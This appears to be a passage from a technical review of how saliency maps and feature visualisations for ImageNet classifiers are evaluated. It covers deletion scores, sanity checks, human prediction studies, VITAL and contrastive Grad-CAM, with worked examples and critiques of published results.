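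Vandersmissen and Oramas also tried a version of average drop that keeps the most relevant half of the pixels unchanged and blacks out the rest, so that sparse maps leave about as much visible as smooth ones. The average drop for Integrated Gradients fell from 96.9% to 71.0%, while Grad-CAM's rose from 15.0% to 22.2%, which narrowed the gap between them from 82 percentage points to 49. The amount of the photograph left visible therefore explains only part of the original gap. The rest could come from Grad-CAM producing better maps or from the difficulty of recognising an object through scattered holes.

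This version also changes which method ranks first. RISE has the lowest average drop in the original test, Grad-CAM when half the pixels are kept, and AdaSISE when only a quarter are kept. The differences between the leading methods depend too much on this setting to justify choosing one over another.

*Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2024) found a similar split with other methods and scores. On ImageNet, methods with coarse maps did better on some scores and methods with fine-grained maps on others. One test adds a small patch to the photograph, designed to make the network predict the wrong class, and checks whether the pixels rated most relevant cover the patch. Since the patch caused the wrong prediction, its location provides some ground truth. Coarse maps tended to score higher on this test, perhaps because it treats the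 whole patch as equally important. If the network reacted to only a few pixels in the patch, a fine-grained map that marked just those would be correct but still get a low score.

Gevaert and colleagues suggest that coarse and fine-grained maps may need different tests. *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods* (Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère, 2022) proposes measuring sparsity separately, alongside insertion and deletion. Either approach would be better than a single ranking that mixes a map's texture with its faithfulness.

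### Scores for meaningless maps

A simple way to check a faithfulness score is to apply it to maps made without using the network. Stassin, Englebert and colleagues, in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*, did this with a map of random pixel values, the output of an edge filter, and a bright spot in the centre of the picture. They compared these with nine real methods on 2,000 ImageNet photographs, using a ResNet-50 and a VGG-16, and on 2,000 CIFAR-10 pictures.

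None of the six faithfulness scores consistently ranked all three meaningless maps low. With a ResNet-50, deletion and a version of it that removes square patches both ranked random maps well, probably partly because scattered holes damage the image unnaturally. Another score measures whether the class probability rises as pixels are restored in order of increasing relevance. It ranked the central spot best on one dataset and worst on the other.

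The central spot and the edge map carry some information on ImageNet, because photographers tend to put the main object in the middle and an object usually has more edges than a plain background. If the network relies on the object, these maps will happen to mark some of the right pixels, and they deserve some credit for it. The random map has no such advantage, so its good deletion ranking is the more serious failure.

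Meaningless maps can also do well on tests of other properties. The central spot never changes, so it gets a perfect score on two tests of whether a map is stable when the photograph changes slightly. Random maps do well on a test of class sensitivity with ImageNet photographs, because each random map differs from the last, whatever the target class is.

Stassin and colleagues also checked whether the scores agreed about the methods. They used Kendall's τ, which compares every pair of methods and counts how often two scores put them in the same order:

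τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

This version of the formula assumes no ties. A τ of 0.9 means that 95% of pairs are in the same order, and a τ of 0.2 means that only 60% are. No two faithfulness scores had a statistically significant correlation on every network and dataset.

Stassin and colleagues also found that the same score could rank methods differently when they changed the fill. For deletion, some pairs of fills had a τ below 0.2, although the patch-based version had correlations above 0.85 between all fills. Vandersmissen and Oramas had found much better agreement, with correlations of 0.97 between a uniform fill and random noise for deletion and 0.82 between a uniform and a blurred fill for insertion. They concluded that the choice of fill has little effect on which map looks better. But they computed their correlations across photographs, so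 differences in the network's confidence could have inflated them. Stassin and colleagues correlated the methods' average scores, which is closer to what a reader of a ranking needs to know. They recommend testing with several fills.

Adding more scores doesn't necessarily produce a clearer winner. One ranking in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024) puts a method first on three faithfulness scores and 16th on two others. The method's average rank is 6.2, which describes neither result well. An average also depends on which scores it includes, so using three closely related scores gives whatever they measure three times the weight.

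### From ImageNet to other datasets

Gevaert and colleagues provide the best evidence on whether rankings transfer between datasets. They used eight datasets, with 256 correctly classified images from each. Three contain photographs scaled to 224 × 224 pixels: ImageNet, Caltech-256 (objects) and Places-365 (scenes). The others contain much smaller images, including handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (FashionMNIST) and photographs (CIFAR-10). For each score, they tested whether a method did significantly better than a random map on the same images.

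The results were similar on the three datasets of larger photographs, including the split between coarse and fine-grained maps. An ImageNet ranking is therefore a reasonable first guess for other everyday photographs of the same size, as long as the score and the kind of network stay the same. None of the eight datasets contains medical scans or satellite images, so the study doesn't show whether an ImageNet ranking would hold for those.

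Results on small images varied more. On MNIST, most methods beat the random map on nearly every score. Grad-CAM and its relatives, SmoothGrad and several other methods did significantly worse than the rest on FashionMNIST, although its images are the same size as MNIST's. Stassin and colleagues also found that many methods ranked differently on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. These differences are a problem because researchers often use CIFAR-10 for tests that take too much computation to run on ImageNet.

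The comparison by Gevaert and colleagues can't show why the rankings change, because image size, subject matter and network all changed together. They used a ResNet-18 for the larger photographs, a ResNet-20 for CIFAR-10 and similar sets, and a small network with two convolutional layers for MNIST and FashionMNIST. Nishankar and colleagues found on ImageNet that rankings can change with the network alone. Fresz and colleagues' results on mosaics of dogs and of cats and cars suggest that rankings may not even transfer between ImageNet classes.

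Some basic checks give more stable results. One check replaces the network's learned settings with random values and regenerates the map. If the map hardly changes, it can't depend much on what the network learned. Guided backpropagation, which Oramas and colleagues used for their cat heatmaps, did badly on this check with all eight datasets, while raw gradients and Integrated Gradients passed on all of them. But XRAI, which scores whole regions of an image, passed on MNIST and failed on other datasets. Gevaert and colleagues therefore recommend repeating the check on the data someone plans to use.

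The ranking of two related methods, DeepSHAP and DeepLIFT, changes with the dataset. DeepSHAP applies the idea behind DeepLIFT with many reference images, which makes it much slower. On ImageNet, DeepSHAP beat DeepLIFT on 60% to 80% of photographs for most scores, which might justify the extra computing time there. The difference was much smaller on CIFAR-10, and on MNIST DeepLIFT won on most images for almost every score.

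Even on ImageNet, the faster method scored better on 20% to 40% of the photographs. Gevaert and colleagues found that, for most scores, the rankings of methods agreed poorly from one image to the next. A method's place in an ImageNet ranking is based on an average over many photographs, so the top method may not give the best map for a particular prediction.

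## How are feature visualisations tested on ImageNet models?

Testers can't score a feature visualisation by deleting pixels from a photograph, because the visualisation doesn't rank those pixels. Deleting parts of the synthetic image instead would only show how the unit responds to an image that couldn't be a photograph. A strong response to the whole synthetic image also proves little, because the image was optimised to produce one.

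Researchers test whether people who have seen a visualisation of a unit can predict the unit's behaviour, whether another network recognises the intended class in the visualisation, and whether the visualisation resembles real images. Every question in the prediction tests has a correct answer, because researchers can run a photograph through the network and measure the unit's response. Most tests of relevance maps lack this ground truth.

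### Choosing between two photographs

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested how well people could predict the responses of filters throughout GoogLeNet, an early ImageNet classifier also known as Inception V1. Participants saw nine reference images that strongly activated a filter and nine that produced very low responses, then chose which of two new photographs would activate the filter more. To make the task as easy as possible, one photograph came from the top of the filter's response range and the other from the bottom. The reference images were either photographs or synthetic images made with a popular method that Olah and colleagues published in 2017. All the photographs came from the ImageNet validation set.

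In the first experiment, ten participants chose correctly in 82% of trials with synthetic references and 92% with photographs. Without references, they did little better than guessing. They were also more confident with photographs, and their correct answers were 3.7 seconds faster on average. Filters that researchers had picked for their readable visualisations were not significantly easier than randomly chosen ones. In a second experiment, 23 participants chose correctly in 72% of trials with synthetic references and 91% with photographs, with no significant difference between experts and lay people.

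Photographs might make better references only because the test images are photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that explanations should mainly show how units behave on natural images, so natural images are the right test. That is a fair answer if the goal is to predict a filter's response, but a participant can choose correctly without knowing what the filter detects. If all nine references show dogs on grass, choosing the test image of a dog on grass will usually be correct, whether the filter responds to ears, fur or grass.

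### Covering part of a photograph

Supporters of synthetic images say they can help show which of two features that usually appear together excites a filter. Dog eyes nearly always appear with dog faces, so photographs can't easily show which one the filter responds to, while a synthetic image might show only the eye. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested this claim by asking people to predict the effect of covering part of a photograph.

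Researchers took photographs that strongly excited a GoogLeNet filter and made two copies of each. In each copy, they covered a square of 90 × 90 pixels with the average colour of the pixels underneath. They placed the square where it minimised the filter's response in one copy and where it maximised the response in the other. Online workers had to choose which copy would excite the filter more. There were five groups of 50 workers, and each group saw a different kind of reference. Each worker completed 18 scored trials.

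The group without references answered correctly 60% of the time, and the group with synthetic images 67%. The other three groups saw photographs, a mixture of photographs and synthetic images, or photographs blurred everywhere except the most important patch. They scored 66% to 67%, so synthetic images had no measurable advantage over these alternatives. Two of the researchers took the test and did only slightly better than the workers, which suggests that carelessness doesn't explain the low scores.

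Simple rules that need no reference images did nearly as well. Choosing the copy in which the main object stayed more visible was correct 63% of the time, and so was choosing the copy in which the square covered the less varied area. Seeing nine images of what a filter prefers therefore improved accuracy by only about four percentage points over guessing from the test photograph alone.

The square may cover an eye and much of the face, so the experiment can miss the fine distinctions that synthetic images are supposed to reveal. Some pairs were also hard because the two squares had similar effects, and participants tended to do better when the difference was larger. But all five groups saw the same pairs, so the difficulty of some pairs doesn't explain why synthetic images failed to beat photographs.

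### Larger and newer networks

GoogLeNet is small by current standards, and a larger network might be easier to interpret because each feature can have its own unit instead of sharing one with others. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested this by repeating the two-photograph task with nine networks. The smallest was GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, and the largest was ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. More than 1,900 online workers gave over 130,000 responses about 767 units, and about 76,000 responses passed the quality checks.

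People were right about 80% of the time for every network when they had photographs as references. Most differences between networks were not statistically significant, and none was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet. Training on 400 million images instead of about one million didn't make networks easier to interpret either. People did better with photographs than with synthetic images on all seven networks that had both. The other two were vision transformers, for which there was no generally accepted way to make synthetic images.

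The comparison of synthetic images between networks is less certain because researchers had developed the method's settings mainly on GoogLeNet. Zimmermann and colleagues adjusted the most important settings for each network, but GoogLeNet may still have had an advantage. This problem doesn't affect the results with photographs. A ResNet-50 trained to resist small, deliberate changes to its input produced more helpful synthetic images than an ordinary ResNet-50, although photographs were still much more helpful.

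The 80% figure applies only to photographs from the extremes of a unit's range. For two of the networks, the researchers also tested images nearer the middle, starting at the 99th percentile. A photograph at that level still activates the unit more than 99% of ImageNet photographs do, but accuracy dropped sharply with real references and almost to chance with synthetic ones. People had learned to recognise the few photographs that activate the unit most strongly, but not most of the others it responds to.

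Zimmermann and colleagues argue that the harder test is fair because each unit's responses form a single smooth peak, with no separate group of extreme photographs. But a unit that detects several things could also produce a single peak. If it responds very strongly to cat faces and slightly less strongly to car wheels, the two ranges of responses could merge, and the top nine photographs would show only cats. People would then fail the test because the reference photographs were incomplete. Adding references from further down the range would test this.

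The study also assumes that it makes sense to interpret single units, although a network may spread one feature over many. The researchers estimate that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units with people would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. They released their data to help others develop automatic measures, but their own first attempts failed. Neither how rarely a unit responds nor how concentrated its response is within an image reliably predicted how well people understood the unit.

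### Visualisations that mislead

Even a clear visualisation can be wrong. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) call a visualisation method unreliable if someone can change the picture of a unit without changing how the unit behaves on relevant test images. They did this in GoogLeNet by adding a small circuit.

Suppose unit F responds to feathers and unit D to doughnuts. The researchers trained a classifier E to give 1 for a natural photograph and 0 for a synthetic image. This is easy because the optimisation starts from random noise and never produces anything that looks like a photograph. They then built a new unit A, whose output amounts to:

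A = max(0, D − k·E) + max(0, F − k·(1 − E))

Here k is a very large number. For a photograph, E is 1, so the first term is zero and A equals F. For a synthetic image, E is 0, so the second term is zero and A equals D. The new unit responds to feathers in photographs, but anyone who visualises it sees a picture of a doughnut. With a small change to the circuit, the visualisation can be any picture, including the Mona Lisa. Replacing all the class units in this way reduced GoogLeNet's ImageNet accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

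Their second method needs no classifier. Synthetic images usually activate a unit far more than any photograph does, so the researchers added units to a ResNet-50 that stay inactive until the response exceeds the range that photographs produce. All 512 units in one layer then had almost identical visualisations, and the network's accuracy didn't change.

These are deliberate manipulations, and Geirhos and colleagues say that such an attack may rarely be plausible, so they also examined ordinary networks. If a synthetic "cat" image shows what the network detects in cats, it should activate roughly the same units in each layer as photographs of cats do. They compared the two and found that the network processes synthetic images largely along different paths. This is more worrying than the manipulations, because nobody had tampered with these networks. They also prove that feature visualisation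 can guarantee a reliable picture only if a lot is already known about the network.

The real photographs that activate A most would reveal the feather trick, because they would still show feathers. A prediction test would also reveal it, because participants who had seen a picture of a doughnut would choose the wrong photograph. But a test of whether the picture looks clear or realistic could miss it, especially for a unit inside the network, which has no class name to compare the picture with.

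### How VITAL makes its images

Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, aim for more natural visualisations by giving up the search for the strongest response. Their method instead looks for an image that affects the network's filters in much the same way as real photographs do. It works as follows:

1. Choose reference images from the ImageNet training set. For a class, these are 50 random photographs with that label. For a unit inside the network, they are the 50 patches that excite it most, each from a different photograph.
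2. Run the references through the network and record the responses of the filters in several layers.
3. Sort each filter's responses by size and average the sorted lists over all the references.
4. Run a random starting image through the same network and sort its responses in the same way.
5. Adjust the pixels to bring the two lists closer together, and repeat. The network stays fixed.

Apart from small penalties for noisy or extreme pixels, the process minimises this quantity for each filter:

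loss = (1/n) · Σ (z_i − r_i)²

Here z_i is the i-th value in the sorted list for the synthetic image, r_i is the average i-th value for the references, and n is the number of positions in the filter's grid. If the synthetic image gives 0, 1, 3 and 4 and the references average 0, 1, 2 and 5, the loss is (0 + 0 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.5. The next adjustment is meant to lower the 3 and raise the 4. An image that repeats one pattern everywhere produces too many high values, so the method discourages the repetition that is common in older visualisations.

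For units inside the network, VITAL first multiplies each response by its relevance to the unit, calculated with layer-wise relevance propagation. If the reference images for a beak detector all contain grass, this step helps keep the grass out of the visualisation. Finally, a transparency mask hides areas that the process hardly changed.

Sorting discards the position of each response, which may be why VITAL has trouble with complicated layouts. The failures that Görgün and colleagues show include a picture with an unrealistic structure for Persian cat, a class in ImageNet-cats.

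### Testing VITAL with networks and people

Görgün and colleagues tested their class images in three automatic ways. They checked whether the network being explained classified each image correctly. They used CLIP, a separate network trained to match images with text, to choose a name for each image from the 1,000 classes. They also calculated the FID score, which compares the statistics of a network's internal responses to generated and real images. The table shows the results for a ResNet-50. DeepInversion maximises the class score while matching some statistics of real images, and MACO and Fourier are versions of activation maximisation.

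| Images | Recognised by the ResNet-50 | Recognised by CLIP | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% | 58.8 |
| DeepInversion | 100.0% | 29.9% | 35.8 |
| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% | 360.7 |
| Fourier | 21.3% | 6.7% | 422.4 |
| Real photographs | Not given | 69.1% | Not given |

The first and last columns are weak evidence for VITAL, because it optimises its images to resemble real ones inside the ResNet-50. DeepInversion scores even better in both columns, yet CLIP recognises fewer than a third of its images. CLIP was not used to make any of the images, so it provides a better test of whether they are readable.

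VITAL's lead on FID also depends on which network supplies the internal responses. For visualisations of the vision transformer ViT-L-32, the supplement to *VITAL* gives scores of 147 for VITAL and 2,319 for MACO when the transformer supplies the responses, about a sixteenfold difference. When the ResNet-50 supplies them for the same images, the scores are 174 and 281, less than a twofold difference.

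The CLIP test doesn't measure whether an image is faithful to the network. An ordinary photograph of a tabby would pass for any classifier, even one that relies on a sofa in the picture to recognise tabbies. CLIP recognised 68.2% of the images VITAL generated for another transformer, ViT-L-16, but only 64.8% of real photographs. The score probably rewards images that are typical of their class, whether or not they show what the classifier uses.

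Görgün and colleagues also ran two studies with people. In the first, 58 volunteers rated how well images matched a class name and how well images of inner units matched the photograph crops that most activated those units. They also described other images in their own words. VITAL did best on all three tasks. The descriptions are the most convincing evidence, because participants had no label or example to guide them. The comparison with photograph crops favours VITAL, because it builds its images to resemble patches that strongly activate the unit.

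The second study had 42 participants and used the covered-patch test. For units inside the network, participants were right 95.2% of the time with VITAL, 88.9% with MACO and 87.3% with Fourier. These percentages are consistent with 126 answers per method, in which case VITAL's lead over MACO would be eight answers. All three scores are much higher than the 67% in Zimmermann and colleagues' occlusion study, but that study used different units and photographs.

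Görgün and colleagues report no result for people who saw real photographs instead. This comparison matters because photographs had matched or beaten synthetic images in all the earlier experiments. VITAL also needs a set of real images to start from, so a user could look at those.

### One dataset in several roles

In most of these tests, the training images, the reference images used to explain each unit and the test images all came from ImageNet. If nearly all of ImageNet's lynxes stand in snow, the references for a lynx detector will show snow, and so will the correct answer. Participants can then score well without learning whether the unit responds to the animal or the snow, and they may fail on a lynx in a zoo. Borowski and colleagues used validation photographs, which the network had not seen in training. This guards against memorised images but not against patterns found throughout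 ImageNet. Covering a patch of the photograph helps more, at least when the animal and the snow are far enough apart to cover separately.

VITAL has a more serious form of the problem. In its standard version for classes, the loss doesn't include the network's "tabby cat" score. The class affects the image only through the choice of reference photographs, which people have labelled as tabbies. If someone rewired the last layer so that the "tabby cat" unit responded to zebras, VITAL would still produce the same tabby, because it would use the same photographs and the same earlier layers. Its class images therefore show which features of the labelled photographs the network's layers respond to, but not which of those features the class unit uses.

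An experiment with contaminated references fits this reading. As Görgün and colleagues added 5, 10 and then 20 photographs from other classes to the references, CLIP's recognition rate fell from 66.6% to 61.0%, 56.2% and 47.3%. The ResNet-50 still recognised at least 99.8% of the images, so its recognition rate didn't reveal the contamination. With references from ImageNet's test set instead of the training set, CLIP recognised 61.6% of the images. VITAL therefore doesn't depend on the exact photographs the network was trained on, but the test photographs come from the same collection.

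Görgün and colleagues also tried adding relevance scores to the class images, which brings the class unit back into the calculation. The image for "agaric", a kind of mushroom, then showed only the cap and the colour of its spore print, without the stem. They describe a trade-off between making an image easy to understand and keeping it faithful to the network's reasoning. The tests with CLIP and with volunteers mostly measured how easy the images were to understand.

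A stricter test would change the network but keep the same reference images. Schinagl and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise sunglasses by a white circle, so a faithful visualisation of that class should contain the circle. VITAL would be unlikely to show the circle if none of its reference images contained one.

### Scoring features against annotated parts

Behzadi Khormouji's protocol, the one that compared VEBI with two other methods, avoids asking people to interpret pictures. It keeps only the brightest area of each heatmap and measures its overlap with every annotated part:

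IoU = area in both / area in either

If the bright area covers 300 pixels, an ear covers 200, and they share 100, the IoU is 100/400 = 0.25. Each heatmap takes the name of the part it overlaps most.

A method's score for a part is the sum of the IoU values of its heatmaps that pass a minimum overlap, divided by the number of passing heatmaps from all the methods. If method A has 30 passing heatmaps with a mean IoU of 0.5, and method B has 10 with a mean of 0.6, then A scores 15/40 = 0.375 and B scores 6/40 = 0.15. This rewards methods that find a part often, but adding another method to the comparison changes the scores, so scores from different studies are not comparable.

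The bird photographs came from CUB-70, a subset of CUB, and the faces from CelebA. *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability* (2026) describes the annotations of the full collections. CUB has 11,788 photographs of 200 species, with points marking 15 bird parts and labels for 312 yes-or-no attributes. CelebA has 202,599 photographs with 40 attributes, and its aligned version has points marking the eyes, nose and corners of the mouth. A point shows where a part is but not how much of the picture it fills, so the overlap score also needs outlines of the parts.

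Even the object masks in ImageNet-S treat a whole cat as one region. To run the same test on ImageNet, annotators would have to agree on a list of parts for each kind of object, since a castle, a teapot and a cat have different parts. ImageNet-cats would be much easier to annotate because all 13 classes have the same parts. With eight parts per animal, its 650 test photographs would need at most 5,200 outlines if each showed one cat.

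However, outlines alone would miss much of what distinguishes the cats. Filters for a tiger's stripes and a leopard's spots would both overlap with "body" and get the same name. Annotators would also need to record attributes such as coat pattern and colour, as CUB does for birds. Background features that the network relied on would still count as failures, as in the localisation tests.

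## What do similar classes test that mixed classes do not?

A well-known example in the paper that introduced Grad-CAM uses a photograph of a dog and a cat. The map for each animal's class marks that animal, and a method only has to find the right animal to succeed. A photograph of a leopard is harder to explain because jaguars have nearly the same outline. A map that covers the whole animal would suit "jaguar" just as well as "leopard". People who know the animals look at the coat, because jaguars usually have small dots inside the rosettes on their sides and leopards usually don't.

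Two classes picked at random from ImageNet's 1,000 are rarely as similar as two kinds of cat. Tests with mixed classes therefore mostly check whether an explanation map finds the right object, while tests with similar classes check whether it finds the details that distinguish one label from the other.

### Changing the target class

The simplest test of class sensitivity changes only the target class and keeps the photograph and the network the same. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) reports this test on a VGG-16 with a photograph of a tabby, using maps for the network's top class and for several classes picked at random. Raw gradients produced noisy maps that changed greatly with the class. Guided backpropagation and an older method called DeconvNet produced much clearer pictures of the cat, but these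 hardly changed with the class.

The three methods differ only in how they pass a signal back through a ReLU, the step in a network that sets negative values to zero. The gradient method passes the signal through if the unit was active on the photograph. DeconvNet passes it through if the signal itself is positive, and guided backpropagation requires both. Nie and colleagues show why guided backpropagation ends up copying the photograph. They start with a small network that has one convolutional layer and random weights. For a patch y of the photograph, the map is proportional to

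Σ max(0, v_i) · w_i, over all filters i with w_i·y > 0

Here w_i is a filter and v_i is the weight that connects it to the target class. The condition w_i·y > 0 keeps only filters that partly resemble the patch. Negative values of v_i become zero, so the method never subtracts a filter. The sum of many such filters is roughly the patch itself, whatever the target class. In the gradient method, v_i can also be negative, so the filters cancel out and leave noise. About a thousand filters of 3 × 3 pixels in three colours are enough to copy the patch closely. DeconvNet behaves much the same way in networks with max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small window.

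The proof assumes random weights, so it doesn't apply directly to trained networks, but the tabby experiment shows a similar effect in a trained network. This matters for ImageNet-cats because Oramas and colleagues used guided backpropagation for their cat heatmaps. Although the marked regions changed when they switched the target from tabby to jaguar, the fine detail in each heatmap could still partly copy the photograph.

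This test is harder to interpret when the classes are similar. If a network recognises leopards and jaguars mostly by head and body features they share, faithful maps for the two classes should look alike, and a tester who expects very different maps would mark down a faithful method. Nearly identical maps for "tabby" and several unrelated objects are a much clearer warning sign.

### Randomising the network's weights

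Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether maps depend on what the network has learned. They replaced the trained weights with random values, made the maps again, and measured how similar the new maps were to the originals. In one version, they randomised the layers in turn, from the output layer down, until the whole network was random. In another, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others intact.

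Guided backpropagation produced nearly the same map for an Inception v3 trained on ImageNet as it did after every layer was randomized. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a guided backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map. Both methods' maps also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no network. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM fail the test, while raw gradients and Grad-CAM pass it.

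Whether a method passes can depend on how similarity is measured. Integrated Gradients and a simpler method that multiplies the gradient by the pixel values still showed the outline of a bird after researchers randomized several blocks of layers. The rank correlation between their maps and the originals fell to about zero almost immediately, but it stayed much higher when the researchers ignored whether each pixel counted for or against the class. Both methods multiply by pixel values, so the photograph remains visible in their maps whatever the weights are. Grad-CAM's pass is also not clear-cut. By structural similarity, which compares local patterns in two images, its maps stayed about as close to the originals as those of guided backpropagation.

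A second test uses a network trained on shuffled labels, which can memorise its training images but learns nothing that helps it classify new ones. On handwritten digits, guided backpropagation still gave positive relevance to most of the digit, and a viewer could easily have mistaken the map for a sensible explanation.

Later work questions what a change in the map means. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) suggests that randomising the weights makes the network's output less smooth, which adds noise to the gradients. A gradient map might therefore change partly because it has become noisier. The paper also notes that the result depends on how the tester randomises the weights. The tester can draw new values or shuffle a layer's trained weights, a method described in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024).

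It is also unclear whether the object's outline should disappear when a network's weights are randomized. In *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019), layer-wise relevance propagation still showed the structure of a bird after several blocks of a VGG-16 were randomized, while a modified version called CLRP lost much of it. The paper treats this loss as an improvement, but a convolutional network with random weights still responds to edges, so a faithful map of it might show some of the bird's outline.

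Passing the randomisation test shows only that a method's maps depend on the network's weights. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that its maps changed greatly after randomisation and takes this as a sign that they highlight what the model sees, but maps can depend on the weights and still mark the wrong pixels. The test also compares a trained network with a randomised one, which is a much larger difference than the one between "leopard" and "jaguar". A method that marks the whole animal for both classes can therefore pass easily.

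### Explaining the difference between two classes

A contrastive map explains why a network gave class A a higher score than class B. It explains the difference between the two scores, f_A − f_B, rather than f_A alone. In a network that converts scores into probabilities with softmax, this difference is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. If "leopard" scores 2 points more than "jaguar", the network assigns it about 7.4 times the probability.

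Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, adapt Grad-CAM in this way:

map = Σ α_k · G_k, where α_k is the average of ∂(f_A − f_B)/∂G_k over the grid

G_k is the grid of responses from filter k in the last convolutional layer. Ordinary Grad-CAM sets negative values in the final map to zero, but the contrastive version keeps them because they mark evidence for class B.

Suppose a network has three filters that respond to a cat's head, to plain rosettes and to rosettes with dots inside. Their weights might be:

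| | Head | Plain rosettes | Dotted rosettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight for "leopard" | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Weight for "jaguar" | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Difference | 0 | 2 | −2 |

In a photograph of a leopard, the head filter has a response of 1 at the head. On the flank, the plain-rosette filter has a response of 1 and the dotted-rosette filter has a response of 0.2. The ordinary map for "leopard" is 4 at the head and 3.2 on the flank, and the one for "jaguar" is 4 at the head and 1.6 on the flank, so both maps are brightest at the head. The contrastive map is 0 at the head and 1.6 on the flank, where the evidence for choosing "leopard" over "jaguar" lies.

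Subtracting the map for "jaguar" from the map for "leopard" removes what the two maps share but keeps any errors they don't share. Because the classes are similar, the true difference is small, so errors may make up much of what is left. Grad-CAM's grid is also so coarse that a single cell can cover several rosettes and can't show whether they have dots inside. A bright area in the subtracted map is ambiguous too, because it may have raised the score for "leopard" or lowered the score for "jaguar".

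### Coarse and fine questions

Elisha and colleagues argue that testers should first decide what question a map is meant to answer. "Why husky?", "Why husky and not shih-tzu?" and "Why dog?" may each need a different map for the same photograph. For example, fur texture might distinguish a husky from a shih-tzu but not a dog from a cat.

For questions about similar classes, ImageNet's classes were sorted into groups using the WordNet hierarchy, and small groups were merged with their neighbours so that each has at least five classes. The car group has ten, including sports car, convertible, minivan and ambulance. When a question involves two classes, A is the network's top prediction and B is the next-highest class in the same group. This finds difficult pairs automatically. For a photograph of a leopard, B would probably be another spotted cat.

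They adapt existing methods by changing the score to be explained. For a group, they add up the scores of its classes. To compare a class with the rest of its group, they subtract the sum of the other scores from the score of that class. Subtracting the sum can distort the map. If the head filter in the example adds 4 to each of the scores for "leopard" and five other cats, its contribution is 4 − 20 = −16. The head then looks like strong evidence against "leopard", although it raises all six scores equally. Subtracting the average of the other scores would give 0.

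Elisha and colleagues then black out the most relevant 10% to 90% of the pixels in steps and measure the area under a curve, as in the deletion test. They have four scores, each for a different kind of question:

- For one class against another, they remove the evidence for B over A and record the gap between the probabilities of A and B.
- For a class against its group, they average the fall in the probability of A and the mean rise across the group.
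- For a single group, they take the mean fall in the probabilities of its classes.
- For one group against another, they average the mean fall in one group and the mean rise in the other.

The table gives their results on ImageNet photographs with a ResNet-50. Higher scores are better. IIA extends Integrated Gradients to the network's inner layers, Score-CAM resembles Grad-CAM but doesn't use gradients, and SHAP is based on a rule from game theory for sharing credit.

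| Method | Class against class | Class against group | Single group | Group against group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IIA | 25.1 | 5.4 | 46.2 | 36.4 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.6 | 4.5 | 42.6 | 32.5 |
| Score-CAM | 22.1 | 4.4 | 41.7 | 31.6 |
| SHAP | 15.9 | 3.3 | 33.2 | 26.9 |
| Integrated Gradients | 13.5 | 2.7 | 27.6 | 23.5 |

IIA, which three of the researchers had helped to develop, came first on every score with all four networks tested. More surprisingly, the methods ranked in the same order on all four scores on ImageNet, whichever network they explained. Ordinary deletion gave almost the same order for the ResNet-50, with two pairs of neighbours swapped. The new questions therefore made little difference to which method a tester would choose. Perhaps a method that finds relevant pixels does so for any question. The scores may also share a bias, because they all involve blacking out pixels.

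The study doesn't show that contrastive maps answer contrastive questions better than ordinary maps do. To test this, the researchers would have had to use the same measure to score how well an ordinary "Why leopard?" map and a contrastive map each answer "Why leopard and not jaguar?". They report no such comparison.

The score for one class against another is also flawed because it doesn't subtract the initial gap between the two probabilities. This gap is positive, since the network already gives A the higher probability. If "leopard" has a probability of 0.8 and "jaguar" 0.1, a map that ranks the empty sky first will keep the gap near 0.7 for several steps, so it will score well without showing any difference between the animals.

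Elisha and colleagues conclude from the higher scores for groups that groups are easier to explain than single classes. These scores can't safely be compared with those for single classes, because each has its own formula and range. The scores for single groups also don't seem to fit the published formula. The probabilities in a group add up to at most 1 and each group has at least five classes, so the mean fall in probability can't exceed 0.2, or 20%. The published figures reach 46, so they must be on a different scale or come from a different calculation.

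### Asking people to judge the classifier's labels

A map that marks the deciding details should help people notice when a classifier has confused two similar classes. Nguyen and colleagues tested this on ImageNet and on Stanford Dogs, the 120 dog breeds in ImageNet. After attention checks, they kept 161 online participants for ImageNet and 159 for the dogs. Each participant saw a photograph with a ResNet-34's top label and confidence, and decided whether the label was correct. Before each question, they saw a definition of the class and three sample photographs.

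One group saw no explanation, and the other four each saw a different kind. Two of these groups saw relevance maps, one made with Grad-CAM and the other with extremal perturbation, which searches for a small area that maximises the score of the target class. Another group saw a heatmap from a separate program that highlights the most prominent object without using the classifier. The last group saw the three most similar training photographs of the predicted class. Each group had at least 30 people, and each person answered 30 scored questions.

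For each dataset, the researchers used 150 photographs that the network classified correctly, 150 that it misclassified and 150 that they altered slightly to fool it. The table's first two columns cover all 450 photographs, and the last two cover only the unaltered photographs of dogs.

| Shown with the label and confidence | ImageNet, correct answers | Dogs, correct answers | Dogs, correct labels accepted | Dogs, wrong labels rejected |
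|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4% | 61.7% | 75.1% | 41.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% | 77.9% | 39.5% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% | 79.0% | 32.5% |
| Prominent object | 72.1% | 61.7% | 71.2% | 46.2% |
| Similar photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% | 79.6% | 33.0% |

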